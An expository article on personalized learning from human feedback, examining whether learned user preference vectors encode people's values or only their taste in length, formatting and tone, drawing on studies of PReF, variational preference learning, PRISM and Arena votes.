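# Do Learned User Preference Vectors Capture Values or Only Taste in Style?

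## How a person's preferences become a vector

A user vector is a short list of numbers that adapts a shared language model to one person. Language models write text in reply to a prompt, and developers usually tune them on people's judgments of their replies so that the models write more of what people like. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pools everyone's judgments to produce one model for all users. Personalized methods also record who made each judgment, compute a user vector from each person's judgments, and use it to steer the model's replies to that person.

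A preference vector is learned from a list of texts that somebody preferred to other texts. Researchers disagree about what it captures. It might capture the person's values, such as an attachment to tradition or a wish for autonomy, or a liking for short answers and bullet points, or very little that distinguishes this person from anyone else. A company that cites such a vector as proof that its assistant respects each customer's values is assuming that the vector captures values.

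### From choices to scores

Most of this material comes in pairs. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, most personalized methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r, known as its reward, and ties the chance of a choice to the gap between two scores:

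P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. If their scores are equal, each response has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 0.73, a lead of two points to 0.88 and a lead of four to 0.98. The formula allows for slips and changes of mind, which become rarer as the gap widens.

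A reward model is a neural network that computes r for any prompt and response. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They then either train the language model to write high-scoring responses or have it write several and keep the one that scores highest.

A person's choices do not fully determine their scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0, because the formula uses only the gap between them. Doubling all of a person's scores keeps the responses in the same order but makes the predicted choices more consistent, so a wide gap can come from a strong preference or from a rater who makes few slips. When Poddar and colleagues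 fitted scores for different kinds of user, the scores had very different scales, and they had to convert them into probabilities before comparing them.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes Luce's axiom, which states that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the axiom fails in places on votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. Correcting for these failures moved chatbots' ratings by only 2.2 points on average and barely changed the ranking. This is reassuring about averages over many voters, but a ranking of chatbots cannot show whether one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

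### Giving each person a score

A single reward model cannot represent disagreement between users. Suppose one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. A shared model trained on both users' preferences gives the two replies about the same score and satisfies neither user, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Training a separate reward model for each user would need thousands of comparisons from every one of them.

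Reward factorization is the usual compromise. It writes the reward of user u as a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

All users share the base reward functions φ₁ to φ_K, each of which scores the response in a different way. The weights w_u are specific to one person and make up the user vector. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that user u prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(w_u · d), where d = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) is the difference between the two responses' scores on every base function.

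A toy version has two base functions, brevity and tradition. The first scores a response by how short it is, the second by how much it relies on customary or religious ideas. If user A has the weights (2, 0) and user B has (0, 2), A's reward is twice the brevity score and B's is twice the tradition score.

Real systems rarely start from named functions like these. A neural network learns φ from the pooled choices, and the same training run produces each user's weights. The data can be pictured as a large table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a mark wherever that user judged that pair. Most cells are empty, and factorization fills them in by assuming that a few patterns account for all the rows. Shops and film services use the same method to guess what a customer will like from other customers' purchases.

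Adding a new user is much simpler. Developers freeze φ, collect a few of the person's choices and find the weights that best explain them. This is ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't have the false optima found in joint training of φ and w. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) need only 10 to 20 questions per person. They choose each new question whose answer their current estimate predicts with least certainty.

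### The main families of methods

Three groups arrived at the weighted-sum formula at about the same time. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls the base functions reward features. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one, so a user can mix the base functions in any proportion but cannot penalize one. To serve both people who like long answers and people who dislike them, LoRe needs one base function for length and another for brevity, while the other two can use a single function with weights of opposite sign.

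Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, instead computes the vector with a second network, the encoder. The encoder reads a batch of pairs that one person has labeled and produces a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. The reward model then takes z as an input along with the prompt and the response. The encoder computes z in one pass, so a new user needs no fitting, and the spread of the distribution indicates how much the person's choices have revealed so far. Later work has refined this design. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), z influences the reward more when the choices point clearly one way. Lee and colleagues combine an encoder with the weighted sum. They represent each person as a distribution and set the weights by how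 close it is to the distributions of the shared base functions.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an older idea from the study of choice, the ideal point. Every response and every user has a location in a learned space, and the closer a response lies to the user's point, the more the user likes it. Each user's point is a mixture of a few prototype points, and the system stores the mixing weights for each person. With an ideal point, a person who likes brevity can have a best length, below which further cuts make the answer worse, whereas under a weighted sum that person always gains from a shorter answer. A second variant, PAL-B, drops the distances and, as Bose and colleagues note, is a special case of the weighted sum.

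The last family uses no base functions. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Liu (2024) store a vector for each user in the format the model uses for words, and place it in front of the text. This learned vector, called a soft token, works like an extra word that nobody else uses, added to the start of everything the person writes. In one design, the vector is the sum of a part common to all users and a personal offset, and a new user gets only the common part. In another, the vector is a mix of a small set of shared vectors. Under their general framework, P-RLHF, the soft token can go to a reward model. Their variant P-DPO gives it to the language model itself, which then learns directly from the users' choices without a reward model.

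All of these groups report, on at least some of their tests, better predictions than a single shared model gives, but this does not show what the numbers in the vector mean.

### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

Reading a user vector entry by entry is mathematically justified only under additional conditions. Barreto and colleagues read it this way when they interpret each reward feature as a criterion that people apply, and each weight as how much a rater cares about that criterion.

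Suppose we keep the brevity function for users A and B but replace the tradition function with one that scores brevity plus tradition. A's reward is still twice the brevity score, so A's weights remain (2, 0). B's reward is still twice the tradition score, which now equals twice the new function minus twice the brevity function, so B's weights become (−2, 2). Both users' rewards are unchanged for every response, and so are all the predictions. Yet B now looks like someone who dislikes short answers, although B has no view on length. The cosine of the angle between the two users' vectors, a common measure of similarity, also changes from 0 to −0.71.

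The general rule takes one line. For any invertible matrix R,

w · φ = (R⁻ᵀ w) · (R φ)

where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of R. Mix the base functions in any reversible way, apply the opposite correction to the weights, and the reward comes out identical. Shenfeld and colleagues ran into this as a practical nuisance, since it let some of the numbers in their model grow very large, and they added a penalty on large weights. The penalty settles the overall scale. It does not settle the coordinates, because a rotation leaves the length of every user vector unchanged and so costs nothing.

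Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* what this means for interpreting a fitted model. A researcher might measure how similar one base function is to a known concept, such as formality, but a suitable choice of R can give that similarity any value without changing any prediction. A user's whole reward function does not depend on R. In the models they study, a frozen network first turns each prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers, and the reward is e(x, y) · V w_u, where the columns of the matrix V are the base functions. The product V w_u is a direction in the space of embeddings, and R cancels out of it. A researcher can therefore meaningfully ask whether B's direction points the same way as a direction for tradition, although B's second number has no meaning by itself. The population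 direction, the part of a fitted model that all users share, can be compared with concepts in the same way, and Eldagla and colleagues separate it from each person's deviation.

This argument applies only to weighted sums whose weights can take any value. LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and add up to one, which removes much of the freedom, though some remains if no user's weights lie at the extremes. In variational preference learning, the reward depends on z in a more complicated way, but training still doesn't label any of the coordinates.

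### Values, stylistic taste and response style

A direction can have a meaning, then, and the next problem is to say which meaning would count as a value.

A value is a goal or standard that a person holds across situations, such as tradition, autonomy or security. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses two broad dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious beliefs to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. In the paper's example of how the first might appear in a chat, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. Because a value holds across situations,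 choosing the religious reply once is weak evidence of a traditional outlook. The evidence is stronger if the same person also prefers traditional replies when asking about schools, weddings or a family quarrel.

Stylistic taste is a preference for features of a response that can change while its claims, advice and stance stay the same. Length, formatting and tone are the usual examples. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) measure thirteen features of this general kind. They record a response's length and readability, and count its headers, bold passages and two types of list. They also note whether it contains a table, an emoji or a link, whether its tone is positive or negative, and whether it words its claims assertively or tentatively. Bold type clearly fits the definition. Assertive wording is a harder case, because a confident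 claim and a cautious one may not be the same claim.

In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, response style is a rater's habit of answering in a certain way regardless of content, such as agreeing with every statement in a questionnaire or using only the ends of a scale. When choosing between two responses, a rater may instead favor whichever appears on the right, or declare a tie whenever the decision is hard. Fradkin and colleagues include a term for the right-hand position in their model of Arena votes, but it is one number for all voters, so it doesn't capture differences in how strongly each voter favors that side.

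Rating scales leave more room for differences in how people score responses. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate responses with a slider, and they acknowledge that these ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are. One person's 70 may be another person's 90. Converting the ratings into pairwise comparisons keeps each person's order and removes most of this difference. Some remains, because a person who gives several responses the top score creates ties where a more sparing rater would have ranked them.

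"Style" has two unrelated senses in this field. It can mean a taste in text, such as a preference for short answers, and an assistant that caters to this taste helps the user. It can also mean a response style, which is a habit in how a person fills in forms, such as clicking the right-hand answer without much thought. An assistant that adapted to this habit would be adapting to an error. Both can leave traces in a user vector, next to any traces of values, and the fitting procedure doesn't separate them. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this when they let the single variable z stand for a person's lived experience or for the kind of response the person would like.

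### Two users whom the data may not separate

Users A and B show how a value and a stylistic taste can become impossible to tell apart. Suppose each prompt in a series has two answers, one traditional and one secular. The traditional answer always scores one point higher on tradition, but it may be longer or shorter than the secular one. Let d be the traditional answer's scores minus the secular answer's. Each user then picks the traditional answer with probability σ(w_u · d).

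| The traditional answer is | d (brevity, tradition) | User A, weights (2, 0) | User B, weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shorter one | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| the longer one | (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the traditional answer is the shorter one in every pair, A and B make the same choices, A because the answer is shorter and B because it is traditional. Only the sum of the two weights affects the prediction, so (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all fit equally well. Fitting with the usual penalty on large weights gives both users equal entries, somewhere near (1, 1). These vectors wrongly imply that each user cares equally about brevity and tradition.

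Collecting more pairs of the same kind makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't show how the sum divides between the two weights. Testing on new pairs from the same source doesn't expose the mistake either, because the fitted model predicts both users' choices about as well as any model could. The model fails when the traditional answer is the longer one. With weights of (1, 1), the two differences cancel, so the model predicts that each user has a 50 percent chance of picking the traditional answer. In fact, A would pick it 12 percent of the time and B 88 percent.

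This problem differs from the freedom to choose coordinates, which produces different descriptions of the same reward function. Here A and B have different reward functions, but the data happen to contain no pair that shows the difference. Reporting whole directions instead of single numbers solves the coordinate problem but does not solve this one.

Real data seldom line up so perfectly, but even partial alignment makes the two preferences hard to tell apart. If the traditional answer is the longer one in a tenth of the pairs, a person who makes twenty comparisons gives only about two that help show whether they chose for brevity or tradition. Those two are also noisy, because both users go against their own preference 12 percent of the time. What we can learn about people's values from a user vector therefore depends heavily on which responses they compared.

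### Three sources of human choices

Much of the evidence about real users comes from three collections, and they differ on exactly this point.

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues gathered in late 2023, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The researchers instructed participants to discuss personal values or controversial subjects in many of the conversations. Participants rated up to four responses to their opening message on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from swaying the ratings.

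Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang and colleagues, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each opening prompt, people chose among four responses. A model wrote three of these together, with instructions to make them differ in values. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so there is more data on each person.

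Arena collects votes from anyone who visits its website. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous, randomly chosen models, and chooses one, declares a tie or rejects both. The answers vary a great deal in length and formatting, but nobody arranges for them to differ in values. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the site's public ranking has corrected for length, headers, lists and bold type by default since May 2025.

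## The case that user vectors capture values

The case that user vectors capture values is that if someone's values affect which responses they like, a model that predicts their choices well has probably picked up some of those values. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) defends the premise that values affect preferences. Gârbacea objects that pooling everybody's judgments treats disagreement as noise, when much of it reflects real differences between people. What a person prefers depends on the task and on their expertise, culture and situation, but Gârbacea adds, "Underlying all preferences are individual values and beliefs." Averaging people's views on politics, privacy, risk or morality therefore imposes a particular set of values on everyone.

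Gârbacea gives the example of people who like responses that admit uncertainty, which may reflect epistemic humility, a reluctance to claim more knowledge than one has. Others like confident answers, which may reflect a different attitude to authority and expertise. If some apparent tastes in style do reflect values in this way, a vector that records a liking for cautious wording indirectly records a value.

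The same preference can have other causes, though. A doctor may want caveats because she knows the exceptions, and her vector could look just like that of someone who is humble about knowledge in general. Most of Gârbacea's other examples concern style or expertise: concise definitions or detailed explanations, formal notation or analogies, direct answers or nuanced ones. Gârbacea also thinks people's preferences shift with urgency, stress and the stakes of a decision, in ways that no static model can capture. A fixed user vector is a static model, so on this view it could capture at most the part of a person's preferences that does not change.

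The second half of the argument, from good predictions to captured values, needs more support. Barreto and colleagues show why with a simple game in which 51 percent of people prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another. A system that picks a response without knowing who is asking can satisfy at most 51 percent of them, while one that knows each person's preference can satisfy everyone. Personalization helps just as much in this game whether people disagree about bullet points or religion. To find out which kind of disagreement a method has learned, we need to know who its test users were and what they disagreed about.

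### Test users made from traits

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has the best-known result with real people. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer was the default output of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a revision of it that PReF had selected for that person. The volunteers preferred the selected answer 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6. (The paper's abstract mentions only 10 responses per user, but the volunteers gave 15.)

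Although the volunteers were real, PReF learned its base functions from the choices of simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven pairs of opposite traits: verbose or concise, formal or informal, humorous or serious, engaging or unengaging, polite or rude, enthusiastic or demure, and confident or uncertain. They created a user for each of the 84 possible combinations of two traits from different pairs. GPT-4o simulated each user, with an instruction stating which two kinds of response that user preferred.

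The researchers generated a large pool of revised answers, each following traits chosen at random from the same set of traits, and PReF showed volunteers the one that best fitted their weights. The revisions were designed to differ in features such as length, humor and politeness, not in moral or political stance. The experiment shows that 15 choices are enough to improve on GPT-4o's default manner for many people, but it could not show that PReF had found anyone's values.

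The 67 percent also doesn't measure personalization alone. Each volunteer compared an answer selected for them with the default, not with one selected for someone else. If most volunteers liked, say, more engaging answers than GPT-4o gives by default, the selected answers would win even if PReF had learned nothing about individuals. Some volunteers chose the selected answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this difference to the small set of traits.

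Gârbacea connects the contrast in the confident–uncertain pair with epistemic humility. In the simulation, however, a user prefers uncertain answers because it is instructed to. PReF can recover this preference, but the preference doesn't come from humility.

Barreto and colleagues built simulated users from 13 simple features of a response, including its length, its average word length, the share of its characters that are vowels or punctuation, the share of its words that are adverbs, and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible users. The model had no access to these features and had to learn its own from the choices of 60 training users.

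For 500 new simulated users, the model correctly predicted 54.8 percent of choices after one example from each user, 70.5 percent after ten, and 79 percent after 90. A model that ignores who is choosing predicted 62.6 percent. These gains are good evidence that a weighted sum of features can capture unfamiliar tastes from little data. Barreto and colleagues chose features that a program can compute exactly and that are neither good nor bad in themselves. Because of that choice, no simulated user can prefer an answer for the advice it gives or the side it takes.

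### Test users made from reward models

Another way to simulate people is to use models trained on human judgments. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from leading language models of the time. They wanted answers of similar quality that would divide people, including along political and cultural lines. Ten published reward models scored every answer. Each simulated user is a set of ten random weights, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores.

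The parameter α controls the weights. When α is very small, nearly all of each user's weight falls on a single reward model, so the population is close to ten types of user. As α increases, the weights even out and the users agree more with one another.

These users might hold something like values, because the reward models learned from people who presumably had some. To see what drives the simulated choices, Zollo and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of 1,000 users. The users tended to favor educational answers and dislike very formal ones, to varying degrees. The regressions also covered emotions such as caring and optimism, along with length, parts of speech and formatting, but none of these features is a value.

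Zollo and colleagues also compared the simulated population's opinions with those of real demographic groups. Its representativeness scores were 0.833 for Black respondents, 0.832 for white respondents, 0.838 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.831 for those earning $100,000 or more. The language models in the comparison scored slightly lower. But we can learn little about any one simulated user's values from a population that resembles all four groups about equally. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely reproduce human behavior, and offer them as a demanding setting for developing methods.

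PersonalLLM also suits reward factorization unusually well because its users' preferences are weighted sums of shared scoring functions, the form that the method uses to model people's preferences. Lee and colleagues tested their variational version on these users and on two sets of human choices. With α at 0.001, where the PersonalLLM users differ most, their method predicted 95.3 percent of choices. A single shared model predicted 90.4 percent, so even these users evidently agree about most pairs. On the human choices, their method predicted 61.8 percent and the shared model 60.1 percent for PRISM, and 62.9 and 60.9 percent for choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

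The advantage is about five points on simulated users and about two on real ones. The smaller gain on PRISM could come from values or style, and overall accuracy does not show which. PRISM has only 5.7 conversations per person on average, which leaves any method little to learn from.

PAL, the ideal-point method, has had mixed results in other groups' tests. Lee and colleagues found it slightly more accurate than the shared model on PRISM, at 60.8 percent, but slightly less accurate on their most diverse simulated users, at 89 percent. Shenfeld and colleagues compared three methods on their trait-based users by how often personalized answers beat unpersonalized ones. After ten choices per user, the win rates were 83 percent for PReF, 80 percent for variational preference learning and 59 percent for PAL. These win rates measure how well each method recovers traits such as conciseness and formality.

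Barreto and colleagues also used reward models in place of people, which they describe as modeling groups of real users. They removed pairs on which nearly all the reward models agreed, trained on all but one of the models, and treated the remaining one as a new user. Reward features matched or beat the shared model in most cases. Each reward model averages over many people, though, so the test shows that the method can adapt to a group's average taste. They expect a larger advantage with individuals but did not test any.

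### Simulated users with stated values

One experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues gives simulated users something like values. PRISM's participants described their values and guiding principles in a survey, along with their background and the behavior they wanted from an assistant. PReF needs many people to judge the same pair of responses, but PRISM's participants mostly judged different pairs. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4o the survey profiles and asked which response each person would prefer, collecting 50 simulated judgments per pair.

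After ten of these judgments from a new user, a language model acting as judge preferred PReF's answers to unpersonalized ones 80.2 percent of the time. It preferred answers based on instructions that the participants had written for their own assistants only 61.9 percent of the time. This is the simulated result most favorable to the view that vectors capture values, because PReF succeeded with users whose profiles included values.

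This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a profile mixes values with requests about style. In the example Shenfeld and colleagues give, a woman who values kindness and loyalty also asks for concise answers, and the win rate does not show which part of the profile PReF captured. Second, the choices are GPT-4o's predictions of what such a person would like, which may be stereotypes. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated judgments of this kind correlated highly with human ones, but a high overall correlation can come from agreement about which answers are simply better.

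| Test | Real people? | What defined the users |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, trait-based users | No | Two traits each, such as concise and formal |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, PRISM profiles | Real profiles, simulated choices | Stated values, background and wishes about responses |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, volunteers | Yes, 28 | Their own choices, fitted with base functions from the trait-based users |
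| Barreto and colleagues, main test | No | Liking or disliking 13 text features |
| Barreto and colleagues, reward models as users | No | Scores of one reward model, trained on many people's judgments |
| Zollo and colleagues | No | Weighted sums of ten reward models |
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | No | The same weighted sums |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM and Reddit summaries | Yes | Their own choices |

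### Reading what a model has learned

Researchers can also inspect a fitted model to find out what its numbers represent. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with the base functions they had learned from trait-based users. They found the main directions in which the functions' scores vary, took the responses at the two ends of each direction, and asked GPT-4 to describe the difference. Its descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The researchers had put these traits into the data, so they could check the descriptions against them, and several matched. The method can evidently recover a style that is present in the data, but this data contained no values, so it remains open whether the method would find those too.

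Lee and colleagues examined a model fitted to real people's choices in PRISM, which could have revealed values. They describe each base function as a preference style and give conciseness, formality and empathy as examples. Their case studies of four users examine how certain the model is about each person. It is less certain about a user with a few choices that all agree than about a user with many choices. This helps in deciding how far to trust a user's vector, but it doesn't identify a value in the vector.

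A description in words would be easier to check than a list of numbers. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with a short text. In its method, PLUS, one language model reads a person's past conversations and writes a summary of them as a person, and a reward model uses the summary to predict their next choice. The summarizer gets a higher reward when the prediction improves. The two models train in turn, so the summaries gradually come to contain whatever helps prediction.

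A toy dataset in which half the simulated users like to hear about cats and half about dogs shows why the training matters. An untrained summarizer described one user as preferring "short, factual information", while the trained one correctly reported an interest in cats. The untrained summarizer's description was plausible, but it described a preference about style when the user's actual preference was about content. The reverse mistake, describing a preference about style as a value, would be just as easy to make on real data, where nobody knows the right answer.

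Nam and colleagues provided GPT-4o with summaries of 308 PRISM participants who were not in PLUS's training data. Responses written with the summaries beat GPT-4o's default responses 72 percent of the time. Another reward model, rather than the participants, judged the responses. Nam and colleagues had trained it to take account of how people rated the qualities of an assistant in PRISM's survey. The result therefore shows that the summaries agree with a model's interpretation of the survey ratings.

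The summaries also helped GPT-4o predict which of two responses a participant had preferred, including in conversations about values and controversial subjects. GPT-4o's accuracy improved by 19.5 percent, but the newer GPT-4.1's improved by only 2.9 percent. Because real participants made these choices, this is firmer evidence that the summaries contain something about them, though what they contain could still be a taste in style. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users read and edit their summaries, which would allow a direct check because users can say whether a description of their values is right.

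Another approach is to look for the part of a person's preferences that lasts. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) gives each user two vectors of 256 numbers, one that carries over between sessions and one that resets to zero each session. The assistant keeps notes of what a user has asked for, such as type hints in code, and uses the vectors to help choose which notes to show the language model. If the user's next message contains a word like "thanks", the vectors move toward the notes just used, and a word like "redo" moves them away.

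Hao and colleagues tested the system on 60 simulated users, who each worked on mathematics and programming problems over 60 sessions. The users had an average of 43 preferences each, all about style, including how to lay out a derivation and how to format code. The researchers compared every pair of users to see whether those with more preferences in common also had more similar lasting vectors. The rank correlation was 0.040, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

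Hao and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many preferences the two users shared. The pairs with the most and the fewest shared preferences differed significantly for the lasting vector (p = 0.006) but not for the session vector (p = 0.586). The researchers conclude that the design separates "stable user identity" from adaptation to a session, but a correlation this small is weak support for that. The p-values are also hard to interpret because each user belongs to 59 of the 1,770 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

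Even a much stronger result would not settle whether user vectors capture values. A value must last across situations, but a habit of wanting every algebraic step written out can last too. Hao and colleagues leave preferences beyond style and tests with real users to future work.

### Predicting choices on a new topic

Researchers can test the view that vectors capture values. If a vector has captured someone's attachment to tradition from their choices about grief, it should also predict their choices about schools, even when the answers are equally long, equally formal and alike in tone. A vector that captured only a taste for short answers could not predict those choices.

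In the earlier example, user A cares only about brevity and user B only about tradition. Suppose a traditional and a secular answer about schools are equally long and differ by one point on tradition. A picks the traditional answer half the time, and B picks it 88 percent of the time. If the users' vectors were learned from conversations about grief in which the traditional answer was always shorter, both vectors would be near (1, 1), and both would predict a 73 percent chance of picking the traditional answer about schools.

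A test that only compared accuracy with chance would count this as a success. Always predicting the traditional answer is right 50 percent of the time for A and 88 percent for B, or 69 percent overall, which is well above chance. But the vectors do not distinguish A from B. The test therefore needs to check whether a person's own vector predicts their choices better than another person's vector does, or better than a model that all users share. These vectors would fail that test, because swapping them would not change the predictions.

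Nam and colleagues ran a test close to this one on PRISM. They learned about each participant from five conversations and predicted the person's choices in a sixth, assuming that preferences stay the same when the topic changes. PLUS, which uses a summary of each user instead of a vector, predicted 62.9 percent of choices correctly, compared with 59.8 percent for a shared model. Variational preference learning, which uses a user vector, reached 60.4 percent. Some information about the participants was therefore useful in the new conversation, but the vector added little. The responses still differed in style, so a lasting taste in style could explain the whole gain. Nam and colleagues write that a useful summary should describe "the general style of conversations the user prefers to have".

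A failed test would be harder to interpret than a successful one. The vector might not capture values, or the base functions might detect tradition in a conversation about grief but miss it in one about schools. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by learning the base functions from other people's choices on both topics, then estimating the new person's weights from the first topic alone. If those weights fail to predict the person's choices on the second topic, unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to be the reason.

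## The case that user vectors capture taste in style

Researchers assigned stylistic tastes to many of the test users in these experiments. Real people's vectors can capture stylistic taste only if people's tastes differ and the differences affect which responses they choose, so a taste that nearly everyone shares, such as liking longer answers, is not enough.

### Shared bias and individual taste

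In a weighted-sum model, we can split user u's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the shared part, which gives the population direction, and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. Suppose every user gives length a weight of 0.4. Then w̄ contains the 0.4, every deviation is zero, and one shared reward model predicts everybody's choices as well as personal ones would. Every user's vector would include a liking for length, but it would not distinguish one person from another. Now suppose half the users have a weight of 1.4 and the other half −0.6. The average is still 0.4, but the vectors now separate people who like long answers from people who dislike them. Eldagla and colleagues fit the two parts separately, so they can set every deviation to zero and measure how much worse the predictions become.

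Early research on style in human feedback studied preferences that raters share. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained language models with rewards learned from three preference datasets, then compared outputs of similar length from before and after training. On one dataset of human judgments of long answers to questions, features other than length accounted for only 2 percent of the gain in reward. Simulated judges preferred a model rewarded for length alone to the untrained version 56 percent of the time, against 58 percent for a model trained on the learned reward. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write both assertively and cautiously, and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of quality, though the assertive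 answers may also have been better. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) lists verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth as qualities that influence both people and model judges.

Arena's correction for style also concerns the shared part of preference. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, gave each feature a single coefficient for all voters. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena later added emoji and sentiment, and found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. On a similar French site, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds that bold text and varied vocabulary have the most stable association with votes. Such a coefficient is an average, so it could be the same whether voters agree or are sharply divided.

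### How far people differ

People might disagree about which chatbots are best. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which are updated after each contest.

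These low correlations are weak evidence that users' tastes differ. Users averaged 59 prompts each and there were 20 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared about six times in a typical user's record. Rankings based on so few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everyone had the same tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues say the two methods' results differ because the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but the model could also be more sensitive to noise. Disagreement about chatbots also doesn't show which features of their answers people disagree about.

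Fradkin and colleagues address that problem using English-language Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They fitted a model of voters' choices to 115,396 votes and tested it on another 12,921. Their model is also a weighted sum, but they named and measured its features beforehand, so its coordinates can't be rotated freely. The features include their thirteen measures of style, the chatbot that wrote the response and three of that chatbot's attributes.

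It also includes factual accuracy, which a language model, GLM 5.2, scored from 0 to 10 for each response, with instructions to ignore style. Without this score, a preference for correct answers could be mistaken for a preference for long or well-formatted ones, if correct answers tend to be longer and better formatted.

An ordinary choice model gives each feature a single weight for everybody. Fradkin and colleagues use a random-coefficients model, which assumes that each feature's weight follows a bell curve across people. The model estimates the center of the curve, which is the average taste, and its width, which is how much people differ, but not any particular person's weight.

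Arena's option to reject both responses gives some information about how people differ, even when nobody has linked votes to individuals. Suppose half of all voters love tables, with a weight of 2, and half hate them, with a weight of −2. A plain response and the option of rejecting both are each worth 0.

- If both responses are plain, 33 percent of voters reject both.
- If one response has a table, each group has something it can accept, and only 29 percent reject both.
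- If both have tables, the people who hate tables have no good choice, and 43 percent reject both.

A single weight shared by everyone could not produce this pattern, because it would move the second and third figures in the same direction. Fradkin and colleagues estimate the spreads from many such patterns at once.

The main results are below. Spread is the standard deviation of the weights across users, in Bradley–Terry score units. The weights for length and bold text are per standard deviation of the feature, and the other weights are for the feature's presence.

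| Feature | Average weight | Spread across users | Spread × variation between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Assertive wording | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Positive tone | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For most of these features, the average weight is small and the spread is large, so people disagree about whether the feature is good or bad. A voter with average tastes prefers a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54 percent of the time, but 42 percent of users prefer the one without. Emoji also have a positive average weight, but 46 percent of users dislike them. A ranking that corrects for the average taste would miss almost all of this disagreement.

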